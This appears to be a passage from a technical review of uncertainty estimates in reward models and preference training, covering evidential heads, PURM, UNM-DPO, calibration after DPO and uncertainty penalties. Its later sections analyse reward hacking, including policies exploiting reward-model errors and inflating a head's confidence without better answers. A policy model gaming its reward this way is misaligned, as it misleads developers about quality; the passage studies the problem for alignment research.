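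Part of the high correlation arises because errors grow as the simulator predicts further ahead, so any signal that also grows over time will correlate with them. When Singh held both the run and the step number fixed, the correlation fell to 0.42, which is still useful but much less impressive. The released model may also have been trained on the recordings used in the test, so it could perform worse on new ones.

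No single multiplier would correct the reported values, because covering 68% of outcomes required a multiplier of 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each distance on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the target at all six distances. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, it was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a bell curve. A reward model could have a similar problem if short chat answers and long programs needed different multipliers.

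The shared trunk was one reason the heads disagreed too little. Each head shared 89% of its parameters with the others, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident. The simulator also fed the average prediction back to all five heads at every step, which kept their predictions from drifting apart. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.

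### Fine-tuned language models

Evidential training can also make language models overconfident. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, applied this training to models fine-tuned for specific tasks, often on small datasets. They blame the usual evidential losses and the gap in the 2018 penalty for overly concentrated outputs.

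Li and colleagues' remedy, IB-EDL, adds an information bottleneck, a training term that keeps information about the input that helps predict the answer and discards the rest. IB-EDL distorts the model's evidence during training, which discourages reliance on accidental patterns, and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the outputs' size. It requires less than 2% more computation than the original language model. Li and colleagues report better results than both evidential and other methods across several models and tasks.

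The improvement is in the calibration of the predicted probabilities, and limiting the evidence changes those probabilities directly. On a question with four options, if all the evidence supports one answer, 100 units give it a probability of 97%, but ten units give it 79%. A model that is right 79% of the time would be better calibrated with the lower figure, whether or not ten is a meaningful amount of evidence.

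IB-EDL addresses the criticism that evidential fine-tuning makes predictions too extreme. The concentration still isn't a count of data, because its scale depends on the weight the developer chooses for the penalty on large outputs. The experiments also used tasks with correct answers, so they don't show what would happen with preferences annotators disagree about.

### Flipped labels and unfamiliar domains

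Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty directly on preference data in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their reward model, PURM, outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for each response. It scored 84.2% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the average of five such models.

PURM doesn't use d itself as the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues argue that the same spread matters less when responses have very different scores, so they measure how much the bell curves of two responses overlap:

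overlap = √(2d₁d₂/(d₁² + d₂²)) · exp(−(m₁ − m₂)²/(4(d₁² + d₂²))).

The overlap is 1 for identical curves and near 0 for curves that are far apart. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses.

In the first test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, since fully reversed labels still give a model a consistent pattern to learn. Two comparison methods, one using five separate reward models and the other a single model with several heads, did not show this rise and fall.

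However, PURM could pass this test without learning anything useful in d. For example, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could give every response a standard deviation of 1. If annotators originally agreed on every pair, the best score gap between the two responses is 2.2 with 10% of labels reversed, 0.85 with 30% and zero with 50%. The overlap between their score distributions is then 0.55, 0.91 and 1, and it falls again beyond 50%. Sun and colleagues average the overlap over all responses in a dataset, not just within pairs, but noisy labels would draw those scores together too. A fixed-d version of PURM would be a useful comparison.

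The ensemble's failure is also less serious than it looks, because disagreement between separately trained models is supposed to measure ignorance, whereas noisy labels create aleatoric uncertainty. With plenty of data, all five models could learn the same 50–50 split and correctly agree on it.

For the second test, Sun and colleagues compared RewardBench's chat questions with five unfamiliar datasets, two in mathematics and one each in law, Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty estimates were lower on the chat data than on the others, while the comparison methods' estimates were similar across all the datasets. This is encouraging but has the same weakness. PURM picked the better response on 96% of the chat pairs, so its scores there were probably well separated. If it gave most legal answers similar scores, the overlap would rise even if d stayed the same.

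The overlap can even fall when the head becomes less certain. Suppose a response has the same mean as the others and every d is 1, so its overlap with them is 1. If its own d rises to 10, the overlap drops to 0.44, because a very wide curve and a narrow one share little area. PURM's tests therefore support the overlap as a practical signal of noisy labels and unfamiliar domains, but they provide little evidence about whether d is the right size or even ranks responses correctly.

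### Two defenses from 2026

Liu and colleagues defend evidential learning on theoretical grounds. They derive their pseudo-counts from a generalized Bayesian update, in which an observation can have more or less weight than in a standard update. This derivation explains several common losses as versions of one method and replaces some of their ad hoc parts. In particular, their method applies the prior penalty to all the evidence, which answers the objection that the 2018 penalty leaves out evidence for the labeled class.

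To support their reading of the output as distributional uncertainty, they show that the prior's share of the concentration rises and falls with two standard measures, mutual information and variance. But all three quantities are computed from the same Dirichlet distribution and are roughly proportional to 1/τ when τ is large. Their agreement therefore follows from the mathematics and doesn't test whether τ is right.

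The heads looked less useful when compared with an ensemble. Liu and colleagues added snow, noise and other distortions to photographs and found that the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty followed a different trend from the evidential measures. They take this as evidence that the two capture different things, which is consistent with their theory, but it means that the head can't replace an ensemble when a developer wants to know how much the model has yet to learn.

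They agree with the main criticism from Bengs, Shen and their colleagues, that evidential uncertainty does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. Their new schedule for the penalty doesn't change this. The penalty's weight, λ, rises with the running total of the network's average concentrations, so it grows as training continues, whereas the prior's influence should fade as data accumulate.

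In *Stop Guessing*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend the training but question how developers interpret its output. They show that minimizing expected log loss encourages a network to behave like a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. They propose that an uncertainty measure is valid only if it falls as an example approaches the lowest possible training loss.

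The concentration does not meet this requirement. After a vote for A, the expected log loss is 0.11 for Beta(9, 1) and 0.72 for Beta(10, 10), yet Beta(10, 10) appears more certain because its concentration is twice as high. Li and colleagues instead measure the separation between the evidence for the target class and the evidence for the others. They report good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting likely errors.

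With two outcomes, the simplest measure of this kind is the difference between a and b, which is 8 for Beta(9, 1) and 0 for Beta(10, 10). It is also 0 for both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500), so a pair nobody has judged gets the same score as one on which a thousand people split evenly. That may be acceptable for catching errors, since the model can't predict the next vote in either case, but the measure doesn't distinguish ignorance from disagreement.

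*Stop Guessing* thus answers the criticism that evidential heads rank cases poorly, at least when the choice of measure is at fault. It does not answer the criticism about scale, because it judges a measure by how well it agrees with the training loss, and without a prior penalty, expected log loss keeps falling as the concentration rises.

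## Does training beside a preference objective distort the head further?

Training beside a preference objective probably distorts the head further, but the evidence is indirect. No published experiment appears to train a Beta or Dirichlet head beside DPO with a variance penalty and then check the head's concentration. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has a similar title, but it assumes that the developer already knows the standard deviation of each reward. Other researchers have trained a noise scale for DPO, trained a reward model with a mean and a spread, or measured how well a language model's answer probabilities match its accuracy. Further distortion is inferred from these results and from the loss functions. A preference loss could affect the head through the mean, the scale of the reward scores, or the features that both losses share.

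### An extreme mean narrows the distribution

A Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration τ has variance μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1), so the variance shrinks as μ moves toward 0 or 1, even if τ stays the same. Preference training moves the mean this way whenever each pair has only one label, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows.

Training can make a head falsely confident without changing its concentration. Suppose the head takes its mean from the DPO scores and reports a concentration of 10. At the correct mean for the 70–30 pair, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the head gives a roughly even chance that the true share is 70% or less. If training pushes the mean to 99%, the standard deviation falls to 0.03 and that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

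DPO can reach such a mean through small changes to each token's probability. With β at 0.1, a mean of 99% requires the policy to raise the odds of writing A over B to about 10²⁰ times the reference model's odds. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token in a 365-token response about 13% more likely is enough.

An explicit variance penalty would partly offset this effect. Its pull on τ is proportional to μ(1 − μ), so it is 21 times weaker at a mean of 99% than at 70%. The concentration might therefore rise less than without DPO, but the reported variance would still be too small. With a prior penalty, an extreme mean instead raises the concentration, as in the ICRM loss.

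*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, a method meant to keep the policy from becoming confident where the preference signal is weak. It starts from an estimate, s, of the share of people who prefer A, such as an average over several votes. It then trains on the least favorable share within √(ρs(1 − s)) of s, where the developer chooses ρ. At ρ = 0.1, if the policy already favors A on the 70–30 pair, its target drops from 70% to 56%.

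The distance is zero when the estimate is 0 or 1. DPO-PRO is therefore identical to ordinary DPO when each pair has a single binary label, as in most preference data. Kim and colleagues suggest softening the labels in that case, for example to 95% and 5%. This limits the mean, but by the same amount whether the pair is contested or clear.

### How much overconfidence does DPO add?

In *CATTO*, Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) measured confidence before and after DPO in Qwen 3 4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on worked examples before applying DPO. Every test offered a fixed set of answers, so they could compare the probability the model gave its chosen answer with its accuracy. The table shows the average gap between the two in percentage points. For the last three columns, they trained the model on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and tested it on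 the other datasets.

| Test | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with CATTO | Before DPO, trained on MMLU | DPO, trained on MMLU | DPO with CATTO, trained on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 15.1 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 30.2 |
| SNLI | 25.2 | 26.7 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| ANLI | 24.7 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 17.4 | 23.3 | 16.0 |
| TLDR | 28.1 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 35.1 | 31.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.8 | 25.9 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 17.6 |

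Most of the calibration error was present before DPO began. When training and test data came from the same source, DPO added at most 1.6 points to the error and reduced it on Reward Bench 2. On unfamiliar tests, DPO added up to 5.9 points.

CATTO adds a term to the DPO loss that compares the model's confidence in each token with an estimate of whether that token is correct. It reduced calibration error on all ten tests, by 1.5 to 10.4 points relative to DPO, with little change in accuracy. The loss doesn't guarantee that improvement, because Parikh and colleagues derive it from the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which is not a proper loss and can reward overconfidence.

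*Know When You're Wrong* compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, using the same Qwen3 model and data for each. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 points, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. According to the paper, this is because only supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match how often outputs appear in the data. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO would do to a well-calibrated model.

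The most striking figures are in *The Alignment Paradox*, which put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Wrong answers that the model gave a probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned versions. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. Lower accuracy explains little of the increase. The tuned Mistral-7B made 22% more errors in total but 14 times as many confident ones.

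That comparison combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the chat format. In the three families tested, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when both received the same plain prompts. The paper's training experiment is better evidence about DPO itself. Over several passes through the data, limiting how far DPO could widen the margin between responses cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

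These studies measured the probability of a generated answer in models without a separate uncertainty head. They support the claim that preference training can make a mean too extreme, especially on unfamiliar questions, but provide no evidence about the concentration.

### Reward gaps and noise can grow together

Some preference models give each prompt its own level of noise. If κ is the noise scale, the probability that a person prefers A to B becomes

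P(A ≻ B) = σ((r_A − r_B)/κ).

Multiplying the reward gap and the scale κ by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. For example, a gap of 0.85 with a scale of 1 gives a probability of 70%, and so does a gap of 8.5 with a scale of 10. We therefore can't tell from votes which version is right, and a head that reported κ as its uncertainty could drift to any value if the reward scores drifted with it.

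In DPO, the policy can supply the larger gap. A scale of 2 has the same effect as halving β. With β at 0.1, the policy must then raise the odds of A over B to about 23 million times the reference model's odds to reach a 70% preference, compared with 4,800 times at a scale of 1.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, try to learn the scale despite this problem. Their method, UNM-DPO, uses data in which annotators also rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Each rating becomes a margin c, the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. In one version of the method, the loss is

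−log σ((gap − c)/κ).

The scale then determines how sharply the loss rises when the gap falls short of the margin. In the other version, the scale divides only the gap, so a larger scale also raises the gap needed to meet the margin. In the paper, τ is the weight on the margin, not the concentration of a Beta distribution.

The margin has a fixed size in reward units, so it can in principle separate the gap from the scale, but a single comparison isn't enough. With a margin of 1, a gap of 2 and a scale of 1 give (2 − 1)/1 = 1, and a gap of 3 and a scale of 2 also give (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Comparing the same responses again with a margin of 3 would distinguish the two cases, because the first would give −1 and the second 0.

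Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the scale for a prompt is recoverable unless each response can be assigned a number so that the differences between these numbers equal all the margins. Such numbers always exist if a prompt has only one comparison between two different responses, because the preferred response can be assigned the margin and the other zero.

Real datasets almost never meet the condition. HelpSteer3 has 22,756 prompts with a clear preference, but 22,112 of them have only one pair of responses. The margins could identify the scale for only 12 prompts in HelpSteer3 and for none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2. Even for those 12, the theorem requires knowing each value of (gap − c)/κ exactly, and the data contain only labels.

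### Learning the scale before the policy

UNM-DPO therefore estimates the scale from many prompts at once and does so before training the final policy:

1. Divide the training prompts into five groups. Train five pilot policies with the scale fixed at 1, each on four of the groups.
2. Score each comparison with the pilot that did not train on its prompt. This prevents a pilot from reporting a large gap only because it has memorized the pair.
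3. Train one small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt, using the gaps and margins from all five groups. The features come from a frozen copy of the original language model.
4. Freeze the scale network and train the final policy with its output. Neither the pilots nor the scale network is needed to generate answers.

The scale must lie between 0.5 and 2, and its geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1. A small penalty also pulls the scale toward 1. Without a margin, these bounds would allow a gap of 0.85 to give a prediction anywhere from 60% to 85%.

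The method improved the policy, as judged by a reward model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and scores adjusted for response length, the policy with a learned scale beat an otherwise similar policy with a constant scale on 57.7% of 800 prompts (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%), counting ties as half.

The scale reflects how a pilot's gap compares with the margin. That comparison could depend on disagreement, a difficult task, an unclear prompt or an error specific to the pilots, so Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that the scale measures annotator noise. They also show that the loss can favor different scales for two prompts with identical gaps and margins. In another example, a prompt gets a larger scale only because its responses vary more in length. Dividing by length removes this effect.

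A scale may be useful even if it has little to do with disagreement among annotators. One variant of the method uses a network trained to predict how widely annotators' ratings varied. On prompts outside its training data, the correlation between its predictions and the actual variation was 0.015 when it saw only the prompt and 0.027 when it also saw the responses. The policy trained with the prompt-only scale still beat DPO on 54% of 800 prompts (95% interval 51% to 58%). Better answers from a policy are therefore poor evidence that its uncertainty estimates are accurate.

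The strength ratings do contain some information about agreement. When all the other annotators preferred the same response, a held-out annotator agreed with them 96% of the time if their ratings were weak and every time if they were strong. But the higher agreement could mean either that the responses differed more in quality or that the judgments were less noisy.

### PURM's spread after the training pairs are learned

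The same trade-off arises in PURM, the reward model of Sun and colleagues that gives each response a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d. To predict a preference, PURM averages σ(r_A − r_B) over both curves. Only the difference z = r_A − r_B matters. If the two rewards are independent, z also follows a bell curve, with mean Δ = m_A − m_B and variance D² = d_A² + d_B². The double integral over the two rewards then becomes a single one:

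P(A ≻ B) = ∫ σ(z) N(z; Δ, D²) dz.

The loss is −log P(A ≻ B) when the annotator prefers A. Training estimates the integral by averaging σ(z) over random draws of z. This average is taken before the logarithm, so the loss does not always penalize spread, unlike the sampled losses that made the spread collapse in URM and the robot simulator.

Spreading z out moves the prediction toward 50%. If the model ranks the pair correctly, z is above zero, where the sigmoid curve bends downward, so the spread lowers the average prediction. If the model ranks the pair incorrectly, z is below zero, where the curve bends upward, so the spread raises the average.

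| Score gap Δ in favor of the labeled response | Spread D | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.49 |

Training therefore shrinks the spread on correctly ranked pairs and widens it on wrongly ranked ones. Sun and colleagues find this intuitive, since the model should be more confident when it is right.

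But "right" here means agreement with the training label. A large model trained for long enough may memorize nearly all its training pairs, including those with mistaken labels. Once it has memorized them, they all push the spread down. The 70–30 pair with a single label for A then looks just like a pair on which everyone prefers A.

The push also weakens as the gap grows. When the spread is small, the push at a gap of 6 is about 1/37 as strong as at a gap of 2. The spread might therefore stop shrinking well above zero, at a level that depends on how quickly the gaps grew and how long training lasted.

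Keeping all the votes would prevent the gap from growing without limit, but it would not determine the spread. On the 70–30 pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 70%. Both a gap of 0.85 with no spread and a gap of about 1.36 with a spread of 2 give this probability. Other pairs influence which combination results because they share the same network.

To test the effect of memorization, an experiment could record d after each pass through the training data, both on training pairs and on new pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If d fell on both while accuracy on new pairs stopped improving, the added certainty would come from fitting the training labels.

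### Two losses on one trunk

PURM computes the mean and the spread from the same trunk, and most uncertainty heads added to a DPO policy would do the same. Sun and colleagues do not compare this design with one that uses separate trunks. UNM-DPO doesn't test a shared trunk either, because its scale network uses frozen features. The effect of sharing a trunk is therefore the least tested part of the argument, although the mechanism is simple.

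A linear head multiplies the trunk's features by fixed weights. If the preference loss makes those features larger, the head's output changes even when the head receives no training. In Hong and colleagues' formula, confidence scores of 4.5 for both responses give a concentration of about 10. Doubling the features would double the scores and raise the concentration to 19, with no new votes. If a score were negative, larger features would make it more negative and lower the concentration.

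The preference loss may also remove information that the head needs. If a contested pair and a clear pair both have the label A, the loss rewards a large gap on both and doesn't train the trunk to represent them differently. If their features become identical, the head can't assign them different concentrations. The head's own loss could preserve the distinction, but it provides little pressure to do so if it compares each output with a single label.

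Training the head can also change the trunk. A variance penalty favors a more extreme mean, so if its gradient reaches the shared features, it can change the policy's answers as well as the reported uncertainty. Blocking that gradient would stop the penalty from changing the policy, but DPO would still change the features the head uses as input. Preventing both effects would require freezing the trunk.

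Measurements inside language models suggest where the damage might occur. *The Alignment Paradox* converted the features at each layer of Mistral-7B into predictions of the next token. On confident wrong answers, the margin in favor of the wrong token stayed near zero until the last 15% of layers and then grew sharply. Confident right answers settled at about the same depth. An uncertainty head usually reads the last layer, where the two kinds of answer look alike by this measure. The method measures only predicted tokens, so other information in the features might still separate them.

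Agreement among sampled answers also became a weaker sign of correctness. A measure of how much the answers varied in meaning separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models and 0.51, close to chance, in the tuned models. This measure doesn't use a head, but the drop suggests that post-training can remove a signal of uncertainty as well as change its scale.

### When more uncertainty lowers the loss

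Joint training can also make a head overstate uncertainty. In the likelihood loss for ratings, (R − m)²/(2d²) + log d, a large standard deviation d reduces the penalty for an error in the mean m. Kendall and Gal called this loss attenuation and valued it because it limits the influence of noisy examples. But it can also limit the influence of examples that are difficult rather than noisy. The gradient with respect to m is (m − R)/d², so doubling d reduces it to a quarter.

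PURM's loss has a milder version of this effect. When the score gap is −2, the gradient that would correct the ranking has a size of 0.88 with no spread and about 0.50 with a spread of 2. Widening the spread immediately lowers the loss on a wrongly ranked pair, but it also slows the correction of the ranking.

The closest direct evidence about a preference objective comes from an early UNM-DPO experiment in which Khorasani and colleagues trained the policy and the scale together. They updated the two separately on the same batches and again limited the scale to between 0.5 and 2. The scale ended near its upper limit for almost every prompt, with a mean of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.015.

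This happened because the policy's gap was smaller than the margin on most pairs, and a larger scale reduces the loss from any shortfall. With a margin of 2 and no gap, the loss is 2.13 at a scale of 1 and 1.31 at a scale of 2. The scale network could achieve this reduction without learning anything about the prompt. The policy won 52.6% of comparisons with a constant-scale version (95% interval 48.2% to 57.0%), so it did not clearly benefit from the learned scale.

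Without the margin, the same loss would probably have made the scale shrink instead. Once the policy ranks its training pairs correctly, every gap is positive, and dividing by a smaller scale lowers the loss. The scale would then tend toward 0.5, which a reader would interpret as low noise. A jointly trained scale can indicate great uncertainty or very little on the same votes, depending on whether the developer added a margin and how far the policy's training has progressed.

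Khorasani and colleagues later forced the average scale to stay at 1, which rules out a uniform rise or fall. Under this constraint, policies trained jointly with the scale did slightly better than DPO on 800 prompts, but the intervals for the average difference in reward included zero. For most versions that froze the scale first, the intervals were above zero. The experiments compared each approach with DPO rather than with the other, so they only weakly support separate training. The constraint also still allows differences in scale between prompts to follow the policy's errors.

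### Heads that stop learning

A different failure occurs when a head outputs zero evidence for every class. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) proved that a standard evidential classifier learns nothing from such a training example. The cause is the function that keeps evidence from becoming negative. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it is flat below zero, while softplus and the exponential function become almost flat as their outputs approach zero. Little or no gradient then reaches the network, even when the loss is high.

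Examples with zero evidence are often the ones the network most needs to learn from, because zero evidence is the correct output for an unfamiliar input. On CIFAR-100, an evidential network with ReLU reached 36% accuracy, almost 40 points below an ordinary classifier. The usual penalty on evidence for wrong classes doesn't help, since it can only reduce evidence.

Pandey and Yu add a term that raises the evidence for the labeled class. With an exponential output, the strength of its push is the number of classes divided by the concentration, so it is 1 when there is no evidence and weakens as evidence grows. The push gets the network out of the flat region but never reaches zero. With two outcomes and a concentration of 10, it is still 0.2, whether or not other annotators would choose the same label. The term can therefore become another source of unjustified confidence unless a second term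 opposes it.

A preference head that sets its mean and concentration separately would fail less completely. If its confidence score were −5, softplus would pass on less than 1% of the gradient, so the concentration would barely respond to training, but the mean could still learn. On a shared trunk, DPO would also keep changing the features that produce the score. Those changes could move the score out of softplus's flat region or further into it, and the concentration would then change for reasons unrelated to the head's own loss.

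## Does the signal survive when a policy or an attacker optimizes against it?

An uncertainty signal becomes less useful once a policy trains against it, because optimization favors responses whose uncertainty the head understates. In several experiments, penalizing uncertain rewards still delayed but did not prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model.

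### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The usual method replaces the reward r with r − k·u, where u is the reported uncertainty and k is a weight the developer chooses. At k = 1, a response with a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 1.5, which is lower than the 1.7 scored by a response with a reward of 1.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* derives the policy that this reward favors. Training maximizes

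E[r − u] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy π to the reference model π_ref. To find the optimum, multiply the reference probability of each response y by e^((r − u)/β) and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^((r(y) − u(y))/β) / Z.

Solving this equation for r − u and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

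The exponential makes this policy sensitive to small errors in u. With β at 0.1, understating a response's uncertainty by 0.3 multiplies its odds relative to any other response by e³, or about 20. The penalty affects the policy only through differences in u between responses to the same prompt, because Z cancels any amount they share. If every value is too small by the same factor, a larger k corrects the error, but no choice of k helps if the head understates uncertainty only on the responses that exploit the reward model.

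The same derivation gives a version of DPO. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(gap + u_preferred − u_rejected),

where the gap is the difference between the two DPO scores. When the gap is zero and the uncertainties are equal, the gradient with respect to the gap has a size of 0.5. It falls to 0.27 if the preferred response is more uncertain by 1 and rises to 0.73 if the rejected one is. Equal uncertainties cancel, so a pair about which the reward model knows nothing trains the policy as strongly as a pair it knows well.

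To avoid this cancellation, the paper's preferred version multiplies the reward by e^(−u/T), where u is the uncertainty and T is a constant. This penalizes uncertainty only when the reward is positive. At T = 1, raising u from 0 to 1 lowers a reward of 2 to 0.74 but raises a reward of −2 to −0.74.

The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, and took the uncertainties from five reward models. On 500 test prompts, the average reward was −0.001 with ordinary DPO, 0.021 with the best subtractive penalty and 0.099 with the best multiplicative one, with standard errors of about 0.011. However, the same five reward models also scored the results, so if they all overrated a response, that error would have counted as an improvement. They picked the response people preferred on only 67% of test pairs.

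### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty from a worst-case argument. They imagine an adversary who can shift the reward distribution downward but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst the adversary can do is to reduce the reward to

−β log E[e^(−r/β)].

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, this equals m − d²/(2β). The formula approaches the average reward as β grows and the lowest reward the distribution allows as β shrinks. Taking the average and taking the minimum are both common ways to combine an ensemble's scores.

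The penalty depends on the square of d, the head's standard deviation, so it shrinks quickly when a head is overconfident. With β at 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.25 points. If the head outputs 0.25 instead, the penalty is 0.31. URM's standard deviation collapsed to 0.01 under the regression loss, and at that level the penalty is 0.0005.

Developers usually tune k rather than use the theoretical value 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning k may compensate for miscalibrated variances, and that calibration becomes essential if k isn't tuned. They also show that a standard Bayesian calculation gives m + d²/(2β), which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The reason to subtract uncertainty is therefore to protect against the reward model's errors, since uncertainty alone doesn't imply a penalty.

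### Selection favors understated uncertainty

Suppose a policy writes 64 responses of equal quality, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score overstates its response's quality by 2.3 on average, although the average error across all 64 is zero. If the uncertainty head correctly outputs 1 for every response, subtracting that from each score doesn't change which response scores highest.

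The penalty helps when uncertainty differs between responses and the head detects the difference. In this example, eight of the 64 responses are unusual and have errors three times as large as the rest. The table shows how often one of those eight is chosen; a random choice would pick one 12.5% of the time.

| Reported uncertainty | Penalty weight k | Chance that an unusual response wins |
|---|---|---|
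| 1 for every response | Any | 86% |
| Correct | 1 | 47% |
| Correct | 2 | 14% |

Selection can also create false confidence when the head is right on average. In the earlier example, all 64 responses have a true uncertainty of 1. If the head's reports scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, selection with k = 2 favors responses whose reward is too high, whose reported uncertainty is too low, or both. On average, the selected response has its reward overstated by 2.0 and a reported uncertainty of 0.64. A test on all 64 responses would show no bias in the head, even though it understates uncertainty, on average, for the one response the user sees.

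Real uncertainty estimates can be much noisier than this. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%, even if the models' errors are independent and normally distributed.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, simulated a choice among three options where the worst had the most uncertain reward estimate. A policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that used the true variances. This shows how much accurate variances could help, but an uncertainty head has to estimate them.

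*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) holds the policy closer to the reference model on responses with uncertain rewards. It gives the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref · e^(r/(βσ²)), where σ² is the variance of the reward estimate. But probabilities must add up to 1, which introduces a baseline b, so the exponent should be (r − b)/(βσ²). If r − b equals β, reporting a variance of 0.25 instead of 1 raises the exponent from 1 to 4 and makes the response about 20 times as likely, for the same b. A response whose reward is below b becomes more likely when the reported variance is larger.

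The comparison used 80 policies trained with the variance-aware method and 80 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for each combination of language model and reward source. The variance-aware policies produced more consistent rewards. Some of that consistency may come from staying closer to the reference model, because any variance above 1 strengthens the pull toward it.

### ICRM multiplies utility by confidence

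ICRM uses confidence differently. For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues score each response as

reward = softplus(s) × utility,

where s is the head's confidence score. They call this a heuristic. A response with a utility of 1 receives 0.69 when s is 0 and 5.0 when s is 5, so a policy can raise its reward sevenfold by finding wording that raises s, without improving the answer. For a response with negative utility, higher confidence lowers the reward, and the policy gains by making the head less certain.

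The boundary between these cases is arbitrary. ICRM's training loss depends only on the difference between two utilities, so adding the same number to both leaves the loss unchanged. The reinforcement learning reward does change, as this example shows:

| Response | softplus(s) | Utility | Reward | Utility minus 2 | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

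The mean preference for B is 62% in both cases, but A has the higher reward before the shift and B after it. The loss on a single pair also constrains only the sum of the two responses' confidence values, because only the sum enters τ. It doesn't determine how that sum is split between the responses, yet the reward uses each value separately.

Hong and colleagues tested the score by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to solve math problems. ICRM used eight demonstrations, each pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. The table shows the trained policies' accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500.

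| Source of the reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 37.2 |
| Checking the final answer | 50.4 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 51.4 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8 |

The training had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, which left the policy free to exploit the reward. The policy still learned to solve more problems, so any exploitation did not prevent it from improving. But the 2.4-point advantage over the Bradley–Terry model is a difference of 12 problems, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

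The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. The Bradley–Terry model was built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and ICRM on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only ICRM received demonstrations. None of the runs used ICRM's utility alone. If softplus(s) was nearly the same for every answer to a problem, multiplying the utility by it would have left the ranking of the answers unchanged, and confidence would have contributed nothing to the result.

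In a separate measurement, the correlation between reward and answer correctness was 0.69 for ICRM at λ = 0.1 and 0.66 for the Bradley–Terry model. The answers came from the base model before reinforcement learning, so these correlations don't show whether confidence remained informative once the policy had optimized against it. Recording s throughout training, separately for right and wrong answers, would show this.

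### Training policies with uncertainty penalties

Experiments with the likelihood version of URM support using uncertainty to filter data. In one, Lou and colleagues repeatedly had a policy write several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, ranked them with URM, and trained the policy with DPO on the resulting pairs. Using all the pairs worked poorly and could make the policy worse. When they kept only the half with the lowest uncertainty, URM did better than the reward model recommended for that policy. A comparison with a random half would show how much of the gain came from selecting pairs by uncertainty.

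Lou and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and penalized responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without a penalty, the policy's responses beat the starting model's in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave better results, and 50 was best. They attribute the weaker results at 10 and 30 to the policy having fewer responses within the threshold to learn from.

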